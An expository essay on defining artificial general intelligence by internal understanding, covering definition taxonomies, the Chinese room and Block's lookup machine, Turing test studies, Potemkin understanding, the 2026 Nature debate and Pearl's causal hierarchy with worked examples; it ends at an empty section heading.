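# Defining artificial general intelligence by internal understanding: causal world models, planning and learning new skills

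## Three kinds of definition of artificial general intelligence

Most people who use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) would accept that it means an artificial intelligence (AI) system with abilities about as broad as a human's. This definition leaves open which abilities count, which people to compare the system with, and whether it matters how the system arrives at its results. Researchers adopted the term in the 2000s to distinguish such systems from "narrow" AI, programs that each do one thing, such as playing chess or detecting credit-card fraud.

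Current systems are clearly not narrow in that sense, so the contrast no longer helps much in deciding whether a system is AGI. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said that he personally thought so too. Both were referring to OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra. The AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither had given a definition or a test.

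Most of the systems in these disputes are language models. A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible next piece of a text is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. It does this with a neural network, a very long chain of simple arithmetic operations. The network's weights are numbers that developers set during training by running the network on examples and adjusting the weights little by little until the outputs come close to the examples. (Most of modern machine learning is approximation of this sort, as Bennett (2025) explains in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*) Its activations are the numbers it computes while turning a particular input into an output. The weights stay the same from one conversation to the next unless the developers train the model again, while every new input produces new activations. The "internals" of a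 language model are its weights, its activations, and whatever researchers can work out from them about how the model gets its answers.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. It lets people compare systems without examining how they work inside.

### Impact, internals and behaviour

In May 2025, while commentators were arguing over whether OpenAI's model o3 was already AGI, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor sorted existing definitions of AGI into three kinds in their newsletter AI Snake Oil. A definition can be based on a system's impact on the world, its internals, or its behaviour in controlled settings.

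Their example of an impact-based definition is the one in OpenAI's 2018 charter: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Whether a system meets it depends on much besides the system. A medical researcher, for instance, runs experiments on people. If society never lets AI systems do that on a large scale, then no AI system will do the whole of a medical researcher's job, however able it is. METR, in its briefing *AGI*, lists two other thresholds based on economic effects: $100 billion in profits, and 10% growth in world GDP. (METR is an organisation that evaluates AI models.)

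Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that behaviour-based definitions are by far the most common. These definitions usually take the form of a benchmark score. For example, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus defines "human-machine intelligence parity" by performance on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science.

Other researchers want AI to be humanlike on the inside. They want to know whether a system can "truly understand the world causally", and whether it can reason, plan and acquire new skills "like we do". The phrase "like we do" makes how a system reaches an answer matter as well as the answer. The best-known attempt to test for such qualities is the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges text with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Narayanan and Kapoor class it as an attempt to use behaviour as a measurable proxy for the inner qualities people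 care about. They study AI's effects on society, and for that purpose they set aside definitions based on internals.

The preference fits a pattern in LawAI's *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a review of 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI. Definitions based on what a system essentially is suit people trying to build one, while people who study or regulate the technology usually do better with definitions based on its effects on society or its dangerous capabilities.

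A system can meet one kind of definition without meeting another, as one of Narayanan and Kapoor's hypothetical cases helps to show. In it, a much improved successor to o3 has a language model that is mediocre at chess, but the system can search the web and run code. When a user wants a game, it downloads a chess engine and passes on the engine's moves. By a behaviour-based standard, this system plays chess better than any human. Whether it plans ahead, as an internals-based standard would require, depends on whether the downloaded engine counts as part of the system. Even if it does, the engine's search through millions of positions is not much like a grandmaster's thinking. The system would have almost no impact, because superhuman chess programs have existed for decades.

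The choice between definitions matters more because AI systems are above human level in some tasks and far below it in others, an unevenness that people in the field call jaggedness. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) argues that a jagged system can meet one definition of AGI years before another. In her view, if AI had progressed smoothly, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee to that of a human, it might have met all the definitions at roughly the same time. She points to serious people who declared AGI achieved in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still put it a decade or more away.

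### Where the internals-based wording comes from

The earliest recorded use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about future wars. Gubrud meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can gain general knowledge and reason with it, and that an army or a factory could use almost anywhere it would otherwise need a human mind. In the Google DeepMind paper *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) interpret the comparison with the brain as a requirement about process, meaning how a system works rather than what it can do.

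This reading has some merit, but Gubrud's next sentences weaken it. He wrote that the systems need not follow the brain's design or be "conscious". What mattered to him was that they could replace people in tasks like running a mine, piloting an aeroplane or planning a battle. So reasoning was part of the definition from the start, but mainly as a means to doing people's jobs.

Goertzel and Pennachin (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, made inner qualities requirements in themselves. In the preface they call for "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", and the ability to solve varied problems and learn to solve ones that the system did not know about when it was built. In the introduction they go further and describe a program with "its own thoughts, worries, feelings". According to Jasmine Sun's timeline *Evolving definitions of powerful AI* (2025),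 Goertzel needed a title for the book, disliked the older phrase "strong AI", and got "AGI" from Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind.

Goertzel and Pennachin also used these requirements to assess real programs. The General Problem Solver, an early AI program, repeatedly broke a goal into smaller subgoals until simple rules of thumb could handle each one. It could solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, but they did not consider this a truly general problem because it involved no learning. They criticized SOAR, a long-running attempt to build a unified theory of cognition into software, because its makers had not given it real autonomy or self-understanding.

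Still, they did not want a copy of a human being, and they argued against the phrase "human-level intelligence" because an AGI might work quite unlike a brain. They read the Turing test in the opposite way from Narayanan and Kapoor, taking Turing's point to be that behaviour defines intelligence. A definition can therefore be about a system's internals without requiring them to be humanlike, since "self-understanding" leaves the mechanism open, whereas "like we do" does not.

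In 2023 researchers at Microsoft reported "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. According to Sun's timeline, they used the term for systems with broad capabilities of intelligence, including "reasoning, planning, and the ability to learn from experience", at human level or above. This definition no longer included self-understanding or feelings and instead listed a few mental abilities. More evidence about GPT-4 would not have ended the dispute that followed. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), people largely agreed on what the model did but disagreed over whether that amounted to general intelligence.

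The Microsoft list is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's description but leaves out causal understanding of the world. Some researchers do require it. Bennett, for example, would call a system AGI if it adapts at least as generally as a human scientist does, and a scientist has to plan useful experiments and learn what causes what.

Legg, who had supplied the name, took the opposite approach in 2007, when he and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, regardless of its inner workings. According to Sun's essay *agi (disambiguation)* (2025), they did so because machines might not have the specific mental processes that humans have, and a definition that required them would be too narrow. Legg also co-wrote the DeepMind paper, whose first principle for defining AGI is to focus on capabilities, not processes. Sun finds that definitions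 across the field have shifted in the same direction over half a century, away from inner qualities such as consciousness and agency and towards what people can measure and sell.

### Where learning belongs

Sun sorts definitions under four headings, while Narayanan and Kapoor use three. Both schemes include "impacts". Sun's "performance" (whether the system can complete various tasks) corresponds roughly to their behaviour heading, and her "processes" (whether it thinks in humanlike ways) to their internals heading. Her fourth heading, "generality", covers whether a system can learn tasks it has not seen before.

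Most entries in Sun's timeline carry more than one label, which suggests that few people have held only one of these ideas. She files the OpenAI charter under performance and impacts, the Microsoft definition under processes and performance, and Goertzel's wording under everything except impacts. She labels Gubrud's entry with generality and performance but not processes, which fits his later writing better than the DeepMind reading does. The only entry labelled "processes" alone is the philosopher John Searle's 1980 description of "strong AI", the view (which he rejected) that a suitably programmed computer literally understands.

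Learning is hard to classify because it also bears on generality. Narayanan and Kapoor count the acquisition of new skills among a system's internals, while Sun puts it in a separate category. Morris and colleagues exclude processes from their definition on principle, but they class learning new tasks as a "metacognitive" capability and treat it as a prerequisite for generality.

All of them have a case, because learning is a change over time. Anyone can watch a system fail at a task, practise it and then succeed, without ever looking inside. But a success on its own does not show that any learning took place. Suppose two students hand in the same perfect translation, one having worked out the grammar from a page of examples and the other having memorised the answer key. To tell them apart, a teacher would need to know what each of them knew beforehand and how much practice each had, and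 the mark on the page contains neither. (The AI researcher François Chollet makes this the core of his measure of intelligence, skill-acquisition efficiency.)

In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a user who wants a model to write code with a software library released after the model's training. Given enough documentation and instructions, the model may eventually get it right. It then has a new skill within that conversation, but the skill depends on the conversation's text and the activations the network computes from it. The model's weights haven't changed, so the next user with the same problem has to supply the same help. A human programmer would usually retain something from the experience. The model would pass a test of the skill in the first conversation but fail it in a new one. Deciding which result shows whether the model acquires skills "like we do" requires a view on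 what kind of change inside the system matters, so skill acquisition falls between behaviour and internals.

### Understanding and consciousness

Discussions of a system's internals often conflate understanding with consciousness. Morris and colleagues set both aside under the same principle, because both concern process. They also discuss Searle's strong AI under consciousness, although the passage they quote from him is about understanding and "other cognitive states". Goertzel and Pennachin's use of the word "feelings" makes the two even harder to separate.

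Whether a system understands is a different question from whether it is conscious. Consciousness is subjective awareness, such as what it is like to be in pain or to see red. Understanding, in the sense that matters to most internals-based definitions, means grasping how something works and being able to use that knowledge. A system might work out that a tower of blocks will fall if someone pulls away the bottom one, why it will fall, and what would hold it up instead, all without experiencing anything. A newborn baby presumably feels hunger without understanding anything about food. The claim that *real* understanding requires experience needs a separate argument.

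Researchers can test whether a system understands how things work by changing the situation and checking whether its predictions change in the right way. But Morris and colleagues point out that there is no scientific consensus on how to test for consciousness in machines. Narayanan and Kapoor's description does not mention consciousness, and Gubrud ruled it out as a requirement in 1997.

Leaving aside consciousness, a definition of AGI based on a system's internal workings has three components. The first is a causal understanding of the world, including what would change if someone altered something, as well as which things tend to occur together. The second is reasoning and planning, where planning means choosing actions by predicting their consequences. The third is the ability to learn new skills with about as little prior knowledge and practice as a human needs.

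## Whether correct answers can establish understanding

Any test of causal understanding, planning or learning scores a system's outputs. The dispute over whether outputs could ever establish what goes on inside a system is older than AGI, and philosophers had worked out most of the positions by 1981.

### Turing's replacement question

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, opened with the question "Can machines think?" and dropped it in the same paragraph. Settling it by the ordinary meaning of "think" would, he wrote, amount to taking an opinion poll. He put a game in its place. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead him. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong just as often if a machine took the man's part. (In the version that is now standard, a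 machine and a person both try to convince the interrogator that they are human.)

One of the sample questions in Turing's imitation game is to add 34957 and 70764. The answer comes after about 30 seconds and is wrong by 100. Turing does not comment on the mistake, but a program designed to pass for human would have good reason to make one. He recognized that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking and still fail the test because it works so differently from a person. This did not trouble him, since a machine that passed would be enough for his purpose. He expected that in about fifty years programs would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning.

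Turing considered his original question, "Can machines think?", "too meaningless to deserve discussion". People who define AGI by its internals can't agree with him, so they need a further reason to believe that a machine that wins the imitation game has the qualities they care about. John Searle and Ned Block each described a case in which a machine would win without having those qualities.

### The Chinese room

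According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, some AI researchers were claiming by the late 1970s that computers already understood at least a little natural language. Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) used the example of a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but the program could use stored information about restaurants to answer that he didn't.

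Searle imagined doing the program's work himself. He sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a set of rules in English for matching Chinese symbols to one another by shape alone. To the people outside, one batch is a story, another is a list of questions, and the symbols he hands back are answers as good as a native speaker's. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

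1. If "strong AI" is right, running the right program is enough to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run any such program himself by following the rules.
3. He would still not understand a word of Chinese.
4. So running the program is not enough, and strong AI is wrong.

His explanation was that a program has syntax (rules for arranging symbols) but no semantics (nothing that the symbols are about). He accepted that a machine can think, because he regarded the brain as a thinking machine, but he believed that anything else would need causal powers equal to the brain's to think.

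The best-known objection is the systems reply. Its proponents accept that the man in the room understands no Chinese, but they argue that he is only one component and that the whole system of man, rules, scratch paper and stored symbols does understand it. Searle responded by imagining that the man memorises all of it and does the calculations in his head, outside the room. The man then contains the whole system, Searle argued, but still understands no Chinese.

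A defender can reply that the man now contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. Searle called them "not even remotely alike", because the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. He added that the only reason to credit the Chinese subsystem with understanding is that it passes the Turing test, and the test's adequacy is itself in dispute.

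That last point is fair, but Searle has the same problem. His example of the man who memorises the system refutes the systems reply only if no part of a person can understand something that the person does not. Wholes often lack properties that their parts have (a kitchen with a fridge at four degrees is not itself at four degrees). The two sides disagree about whether understanding is an exception, so the thought experiment mostly leaves readers with the intuitions they already had.

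Searle's argument also applies beyond conversation tests. He extended it to a program that simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain, with the man now opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes. If Searle is right, a program with a perfect causal model of the world understands nothing either, since a man could work through that model by hand too. Anyone who wants a definition of AGI that a computer could in principle meet therefore has to reject his conclusion or use "understanding" in the more modest, practical sense relevant to most internals-based definitions.

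### Block's lookup machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block defended a weaker claim that is harder to reject. He held that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the kind of information processing that produces it. He supported this by describing a machine that behaves perfectly but works in a way nobody would call intelligent.

Block imagines a large team of programmers who write down every conversation that two parties could type in an hour in which one party always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, they might use the ones his Aunt Bertha would give. When the interrogator types a sentence, a machine finds all the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the interrogator's next message, it looks for conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on. The machine would reply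 sensibly to anything for an hour, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", since even a clever pun would be one that a programmer had thought of beforehand.

Block compares it to a man, Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and relays each one's moves to the other. Jones's play is brilliant, but it is no evidence of his own ability at chess. Much the same is true of the o3-like system that downloads a chess engine and passes on its moves.

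Could anyone build such a machine? Take a conversation of only 100 words from a vocabulary of 50,000. Each of the 100 positions can hold any of the 50,000 words, so the number of possible strings is

50,000¹⁰⁰ = 5¹⁰⁰ × 10⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷⁰.

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so every atom would have to store about 10³⁹⁰ strings. Most of the strings are gibberish, but even a table with just one reply to each thing the interrogator might type would be too large. If the interrogator types half of the words, the table must cover 50,000⁵⁰, or about 10²³⁵, sequences. Block suggested, among other things, cutting the vocabulary to the 850 words of Basic English, which still leaves about 10¹⁴⁶. He estimated that there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ meaningful strings for a full hour of conversation.

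Block did not think this mattered. He was attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*, namely the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says, and a single conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a claim of that kind. Someone might amend the definition to require that the system avoid an exponential explosion of this sort. Block's answer was that this amounts to conceding his point, because the amendment puts a condition on what happens inside. (A later reply to him, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, disputes the diagnosis and holds that the machine's linguistic behaviour, and not its processing, shows that it lacks intelligence.)

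So behaviour does not logically entail intelligence. But the table is too large for any real system to store. A language model with a trillion weights has nowhere near enough room for 10²³⁵ prepared replies. If it responds sensibly to arbitrary messages, it must compute its responses by a process far more compact than a list, and good behaviour is evidence that such a process exists.

A good performance is weaker evidence that the process counts as understanding, since a set of simple tricks can be compact too. ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's chatbot from the 1960s, imitated a psychiatrist in about 200 lines of code, mainly by spotting key words such as "father" and returning a stock question. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Block thought that a modest lookup table combined with tricks like these might do as well in a Turing test as most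 people would. How much a good performance proves therefore depends on how well a system could have done using tricks alone, and tricks work less well in longer and more varied tests.

Block's conclusion also gives limited support to people who want AGI to work "like we do". He imagined Martians who behave just as humans do but whose psychology works on different principles, and he thought it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call them unintelligent. His argument rules out certain ways of producing behaviour but allows many others, most of which need not resemble a human mind.

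### Understanding as an ability or as a representation

Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether a system that can correctly answer every question about a subject, without relying on tricks, understands that subject.

On one view, understanding a subject is nothing more than being able to answer questions about it, explain it and cope with new cases. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) comes close to this view, with a framework that people can adapt to different purposes by varying the questions, answers and explanations. On the rival view, such abilities are signs of understanding, and the understanding itself is an internal representation that connects the facts.

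Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, describe human understanding in the second way, as based on concepts, by which they mean internal models of things, situations and events, including what causes what. These models need little data and become more compressed as understanding grows. The paper's example is astronomy, which moved from Ptolemy's circles upon circles to Kepler's ellipses and then to Newton's short causal account based on gravity.

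One practical reason to distrust abilities as evidence of understanding is that a model can score well by using clues in a test's wording. BERT, an early language model, scored close to humans on a test that required it to choose the statement that fitted an argument. One item argued that felons should be able to vote, since a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. The choices were that grand theft auto is a felony or that it is not. Researchers found that words such as "not" helped to predict the right answer. When they rewrote the items to remove that clue, BERT's score fell to roughly the level of guessing.

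But BERT also lost the ability when the clue was removed, so a defender of the ability view can say that it never had the ability. The two views clearly conflict only over a system that has the abilities in every situation but lacks the concepts. Block's machine is one such system. Mitchell and Krakauer consider another, a model whose enormous stock of correlations would give it abilities equivalent to human understanding. They question whether its method should still be called a "shortcut" and are open to calling it a new, nonhuman form of understanding. In a 2022 survey of 480 language-processing researchers, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense, and 49% disagreed.

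Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, also place understanding in internal representations, but they divide it into three kinds and link each one to a mechanism that researchers can look for in a network:

- **Conceptual understanding** is having a single internal "feature" for one thing under its many descriptions, so that "the colored bridge in SF" and a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge activate the same feature.
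- **State-of-the-world understanding** is linking such features into facts and keeping track of changes in the world.
- **Principled understanding** is replacing a mass of memorised facts with a compact mechanism that generates them.

An example of the last of these is "grokking", in which a network appears for a long time only to memorise its training examples, then abruptly starts getting new cases right. Its internal complexity usually drops at that point. In Block's terms, the network has replaced something like a lookup table with a rule.

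Beckmann and Queloz find that these mechanisms exist alongside cruder ones in the same model, which may use a general principle for one task and a memorised fragment for the next. They conclude that researchers should ask which mechanism handles a given task. This makes understanding much easier to study, but it helps less with defining AGI. Anyone writing a definition needs a verdict on the whole system, so they would have to decide how many tasks, and which ones, the better mechanisms must cover.

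### A passed Turing test

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran 1,023 games of the standard version of Turing's test with 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers. In each game, an interrogator chatted for up to five minutes with a person and an AI system side by side, then said which was the person. Interrogators mistook OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of its games. They were right in the other 27%, whereas Turing had predicted they would be right in up to 70%.

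GPT-4.5 achieved that result with a prompt instructing it to play an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses some slang, leaves out full stops, mostly answers in fewer than five words and does not know very much. Without this persona, GPT-4.5 won 36% of its games. Meta's LLaMa-3.1 won 56% with the persona and 38% without it. ELIZA won 23%, about the same as GPT-4o without a persona (21%).

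GPT-4.5 had the same weights under both prompts, so whatever understanding it had was the same, yet its win rate doubled because of instructions that were largely about style. The test also put GPT-4o level with ELIZA, so it does not rank systems by how much they understand. This is partly because interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Some judged ELIZA to be human because it seemed too rude to be an AI. A witness not knowing something was among the most reliable reasons for a verdict, as one would expect when the machine knows more than the human.

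Jones and Bergen argue that surface tricks cannot fully explain the model's success, because it had to seem more human than an actual person each time. But if interrogators judge mainly by surface features, a model can win that comparison on surface features too. Jones and Bergen accept that the game is fundamentally a test of humanlikeness and that intelligence is no longer the hard part. The conversations were also short, with a median of eight messages, and tricks work best in short conversations. This supports the complaint in AI Snake Oil that people keep building systems that pass such tests without the humanlike internals they were hoping for.

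### Correct definitions and incorrect uses

School examinations are a better test of understanding than small talk, and developers have long used them to evaluate language models. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) sets out what must be true for a model's correct answers to show that it understands.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" treats an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that assigns 1 to every valid example and 0 to everything else, with *f*\* as the correct interpretation. People get concepts wrong in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, for instance, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. An examiner can therefore choose a small "keystone" set of questions that a person will answer correctly only if their interpretation matches *f*\* everywhere.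 If language models can misunderstand concepts in ways that humans never do, a model can answer every keystone question correctly while its *f* still differs from *f*\* elsewhere. Such failures are called potemkins, after Potemkin villages, which were elaborate façades with nothing behind them.

The experiment tested whether models could use concepts they had defined correctly. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy, and got 94.2% of the definitions right. When they then had to use the concepts they had correctly defined, they failed 40% of the time at producing an example and 40% of the time at editing one. They also had to decide whether something was an example, and scored 0.55 on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is guessing, which means a little over a quarter of their answers were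 wrong. GPT-4o, for example, explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote a line that did not fit it, and then stated that the words did not rhyme.

The argument has a gap because Mancoridis and colleagues did not give the same tasks to people who could define the concepts. They rely on examples of failures that, in their judgement, no person who understood the concept would make. This is convincing for rhymes but less so for spotting the sunk cost fallacy in a Reddit post, where many people who can recite the definition would probably make mistakes. Mancoridis and colleagues did check whether giving one correct definition was too easy a test of understanding. When they also required several correct classifications, the models were only modestly more reliable on further questions.

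The percentages are also history by now. The newest systems in the study were early "reasoning" models, trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer, and they are no guide to the models of late 2026. Even within the study they gave a mixed picture. When models had to say whether their own examples were valid, GPT-4o contradicted itself in about a third of cases and the newer o3-mini in fewer than one in fifty. On an automated test, in which each model wrote, answered and graded its own follow-up questions, o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o. (That test also required models to write slightly wrong answers on purpose, so some of the failures may reflect trouble with an odd instruction.)

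The reasoning about examinations does carry over to newer models. A test that is good evidence of understanding in people may be poor evidence in a system that makes different kinds of mistakes. Still, the researchers exposed these failures without looking inside any model, by asking for more kinds of behaviour.

### The 2026 exchange in *Nature*

In February 2026 the journal published Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, whose subtitle states that the evidence is clear. They conclude that "by reasonable standards" there are now "artificial systems that are generally intelligent", as quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*

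The four base their claim on several kinds of evidence rather than a single test. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes three levels of evidence, each more demanding than the last. The first is ordinary literacy and conversation, at about the level of the Turing test. The second is gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields, and the third is revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few humans achieve. The four hold that the best models have met all but the third level, and that people judge one another's intelligence by the same kind of evidence.

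In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Gary Marcus, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro replied that benchmarks are narrow and that developers train models to do well on them. They also listed things that models did badly in early 2026, but such lists quickly become outdated. Their more lasting objection is that very different processes can produce similar behaviour. For example, pigeons can learn to distinguish photographs that show people from those that don't, even when the photographs are new to them, but few people would infer that pigeons reason abstractly.

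Their main example from AI is a study of how people and language models rate the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident verdicts. This difference matters, but it is a difference in behaviour, and researchers found it by recording more than the final rating. The study therefore supports broader behavioural testing at least as well as it supports examining how models work internally.

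Vannacci (2026) made a more radical objection in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to the journal. He thinks it is a mistake to compare humans and language models as two black boxes, because only the human mind is one. People designed language models, and he argues that the known mechanism, "statistical optimization of token prediction", is enough to explain what they do without any appeal to understanding. To establish AGI, in his view, someone would have to show that this mechanism cannot fully account for the system's behaviour.

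Searle had argued similarly. He granted that it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to credit a robot with a mind if it behaved like a person over a wide enough range, until one learned that a formal program explained its behaviour. But no machine could meet Vannacci's condition, because some mechanism accounts for whatever a machine does, as is presumably true of brains too. Vannacci can exempt people by arguing that the concept of intelligence comes from them, but then a machine fails merely because its mechanism is known, however good that mechanism is.

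"Token prediction" also describes the task that a model learned in training. As Beckmann and Queloz point out, this description doesn't specify how the model does the task, which could be by recalling fragments or by applying a general principle. Block could dismiss his machine because he knew exactly how it worked: it read out replies that other people had thought of. We don't know that much about a language model just from knowing that it predicts tokens.

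## What it means to have a causal model of the world

A definition of AGI that requires causal understanding has to specify what an AI must know about causes. The usual starting point is the work of computer scientist Judea Pearl, who sorted questions about a system into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactuals. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) matches these levels to the everyday activities of seeing, doing and imagining.

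An association question is about what seeing one thing suggests about another, such as what a symptom indicates about a disease. An intervention question is about what would happen if someone acted, such as whether Ann's headache will go away if she takes an aspirin. A counterfactual question is about what would have happened if something had been different. For example, if Ann took an aspirin and her headache went away, would it have gone away without it?

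The probability of an outcome often depends on whether someone has observed an event or caused it. A falling barometer is good evidence that a storm is coming, but pushing the needle down won't cause one. Pearl writes P(y | x) for the probability of y after someone has *seen* x, and P(y | do(x)) for its probability after someone has *made* x happen.

A structural causal model can answer questions at all three levels. It has one equation for each variable, which computes the variable's value from its direct causes and random background factors, and it specifies the probabilities of those factors. To predict the effect of an intervention, one replaces the equation for the altered variable with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged. *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2008) points out that each level requires more detailed information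 than the one below it.

### Same observations, different causes

Suppose a control panel has two lights, X and Y. Each light is on half the time, and they agree 90% of the time. So both are on 45% of the time, both are off 45% of the time, and each of the two mismatches occurs 5% of the time. Someone who watches the panel long enough can work out every association between the lights. For example, when X is on, Y is on with probability 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9.

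At least two kinds of wiring would produce exactly these observations. Perhaps X goes on and off at random and Y copies it with 90% reliability, or perhaps Y is the random one and X copies it. To find out what happens when someone forces X on, remove the rule that normally sets X and keep the rest:

- If X causes Y, then P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x). Removing P(x) leaves P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.9.
- If Y causes X, then P(x, y) = P(y) · P(x | y). Removing P(x | y) leaves P(Y=1) = 0.5.

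| Probability | If X causes Y | If Y causes X |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Y is on, after seeing X on | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Y is on, after forcing X on | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| X is on, after forcing Y on | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Another year of watching would not help to choose between the two, but switching X by hand a few dozen times would. (There could also be a hidden signal that both lights copy about 95% of the time. In that case forcing either light on would do nothing to the other.)

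### Same experiments, different counterfactuals

Experiments have limits too. Suppose that in a large drug trial, half the patients who get the drug recover, and so do half of those who don't. Let X be 1 if a patient takes the drug, and Y be 1 if the patient recovers.

One explanation is that Y is a fair coin. Half of the patients were going to recover and half were not, and the drug makes no difference to anyone. Another is that Y is X *xor* a fair coin, where xor gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. Patients whose coin shows 0 recover only if they take the drug, and patients whose coin shows 1 recover only if they don't. The drug helps half of the patients and harms the other half.

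Every possible intervention on X or Y gives the same result under both explanations: 50% of patients recover with or without the drug. But would a patient who did not get the drug and did not recover (X=0, Y=0) have recovered if she had taken it?

If Y is just a coin, hers came up 0, and she would still be ill if she had taken the drug. If Y is X xor a coin, then 0 = 0 xor her coin, so her coin also came up 0. With the drug, Y would have been 1 xor 0 = 1, and she would have recovered.

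The trial can't settle this, because no patient both takes the drug and goes without it. A doctor choosing a treatment for the next patient may not care, since the odds are the same either way. But the answer matters to someone who wants to know why this patient is still ill, or whether anyone is to blame. The answer would also matter to the doctor if a blood test could show how the coin landed.

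### The causal hierarchy theorem

These examples are typical. Bareinboim and colleagues proved that information from one level almost never settles all the questions at a higher level, a result they call the causal hierarchy theorem. "Almost never" here means that exceptions exist, but a system drawn at random from the space of possible causal mechanisms has probability zero of being one.

Some prior knowledge of the causal structure can overcome the theorem's limit, but more data of the same kind or more computing power can't. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright summarizes this as "no causes in, no causes out". For example, an engineer who knows that the wire runs from X to Y and that nothing else connects them can take the observed figure of 0.9 as the effect of forcing X on.

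A language model could learn causal knowledge from text, even though it runs no experiments while it is being trained to predict that text. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) notes that the text contains many reports of what happened when people did things. A person can similarly learn from a book that aspirin relieves headaches without running a trial. The theorem rules out drawing causal conclusions from purely observational information, but text that reports the results of people's actions is not purely observational. Whether a particular model has learned such things is an empirical question.

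### From causal models to "world models"

*Building machines that learn and think like people* (2017), by Brenden Lake and colleagues, argued that humanlike AI should build causal models of the world that support explanation and understanding, rather than only recognise patterns. People mean something close to this when they say they want a system to understand the world "like we do".

There is evidence that people learn this way. According to Bareinboim and colleagues, developmental psychologists have found that children explore the world much as scientists do, by asking "why?" and "what if?", forming hypotheses about causes, and testing them by interfering with things.

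AI researchers now more often use the term "world model", which can mean something much weaker than a causal model. Zhu calls the term's meaning "surprisingly ambiguous" and finds people using it for models of how an environment changes, video generators, learned simulators, and systems that predict observations and actions together. Zhu's own definition covers any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that helps with understanding, prediction or decisions.

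Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, complains of the same inconsistency. The term "world model" traditionally meant an explicit component that a system could run to simulate possible futures. Researchers now also use it for implicit representations inside a network without such a component.

Two distinctions help sort out these uses. The first is between representing the present state of an environment and predicting what will happen next. A program that tracks where every piece stands on a chessboard has a model of the state, but it might not represent how a knight can move. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, reserve the term "world model" for predictive models, which a system could use to plan.

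Predicting what comes next is also different from predicting what an action would change. A video generator trained only on recordings might learn that open umbrellas and wet streets appear together. It would count as a world model under Zhu's definition, but it could not tell from that correlation alone whether the streets would dry if everyone closed their umbrellas.

Human understanding seems to include all three of Pearl's levels. In Oh's example, someone who sees a photograph of a diver in mid-air assumes there is a pool below, expects a splash, and knows the dive would have been a catastrophe if the pool had been empty. A definition of AGI that requires "a world model" without further detail doesn't specify which of these abilities a system needs.

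### How good decisions can reveal a causal model

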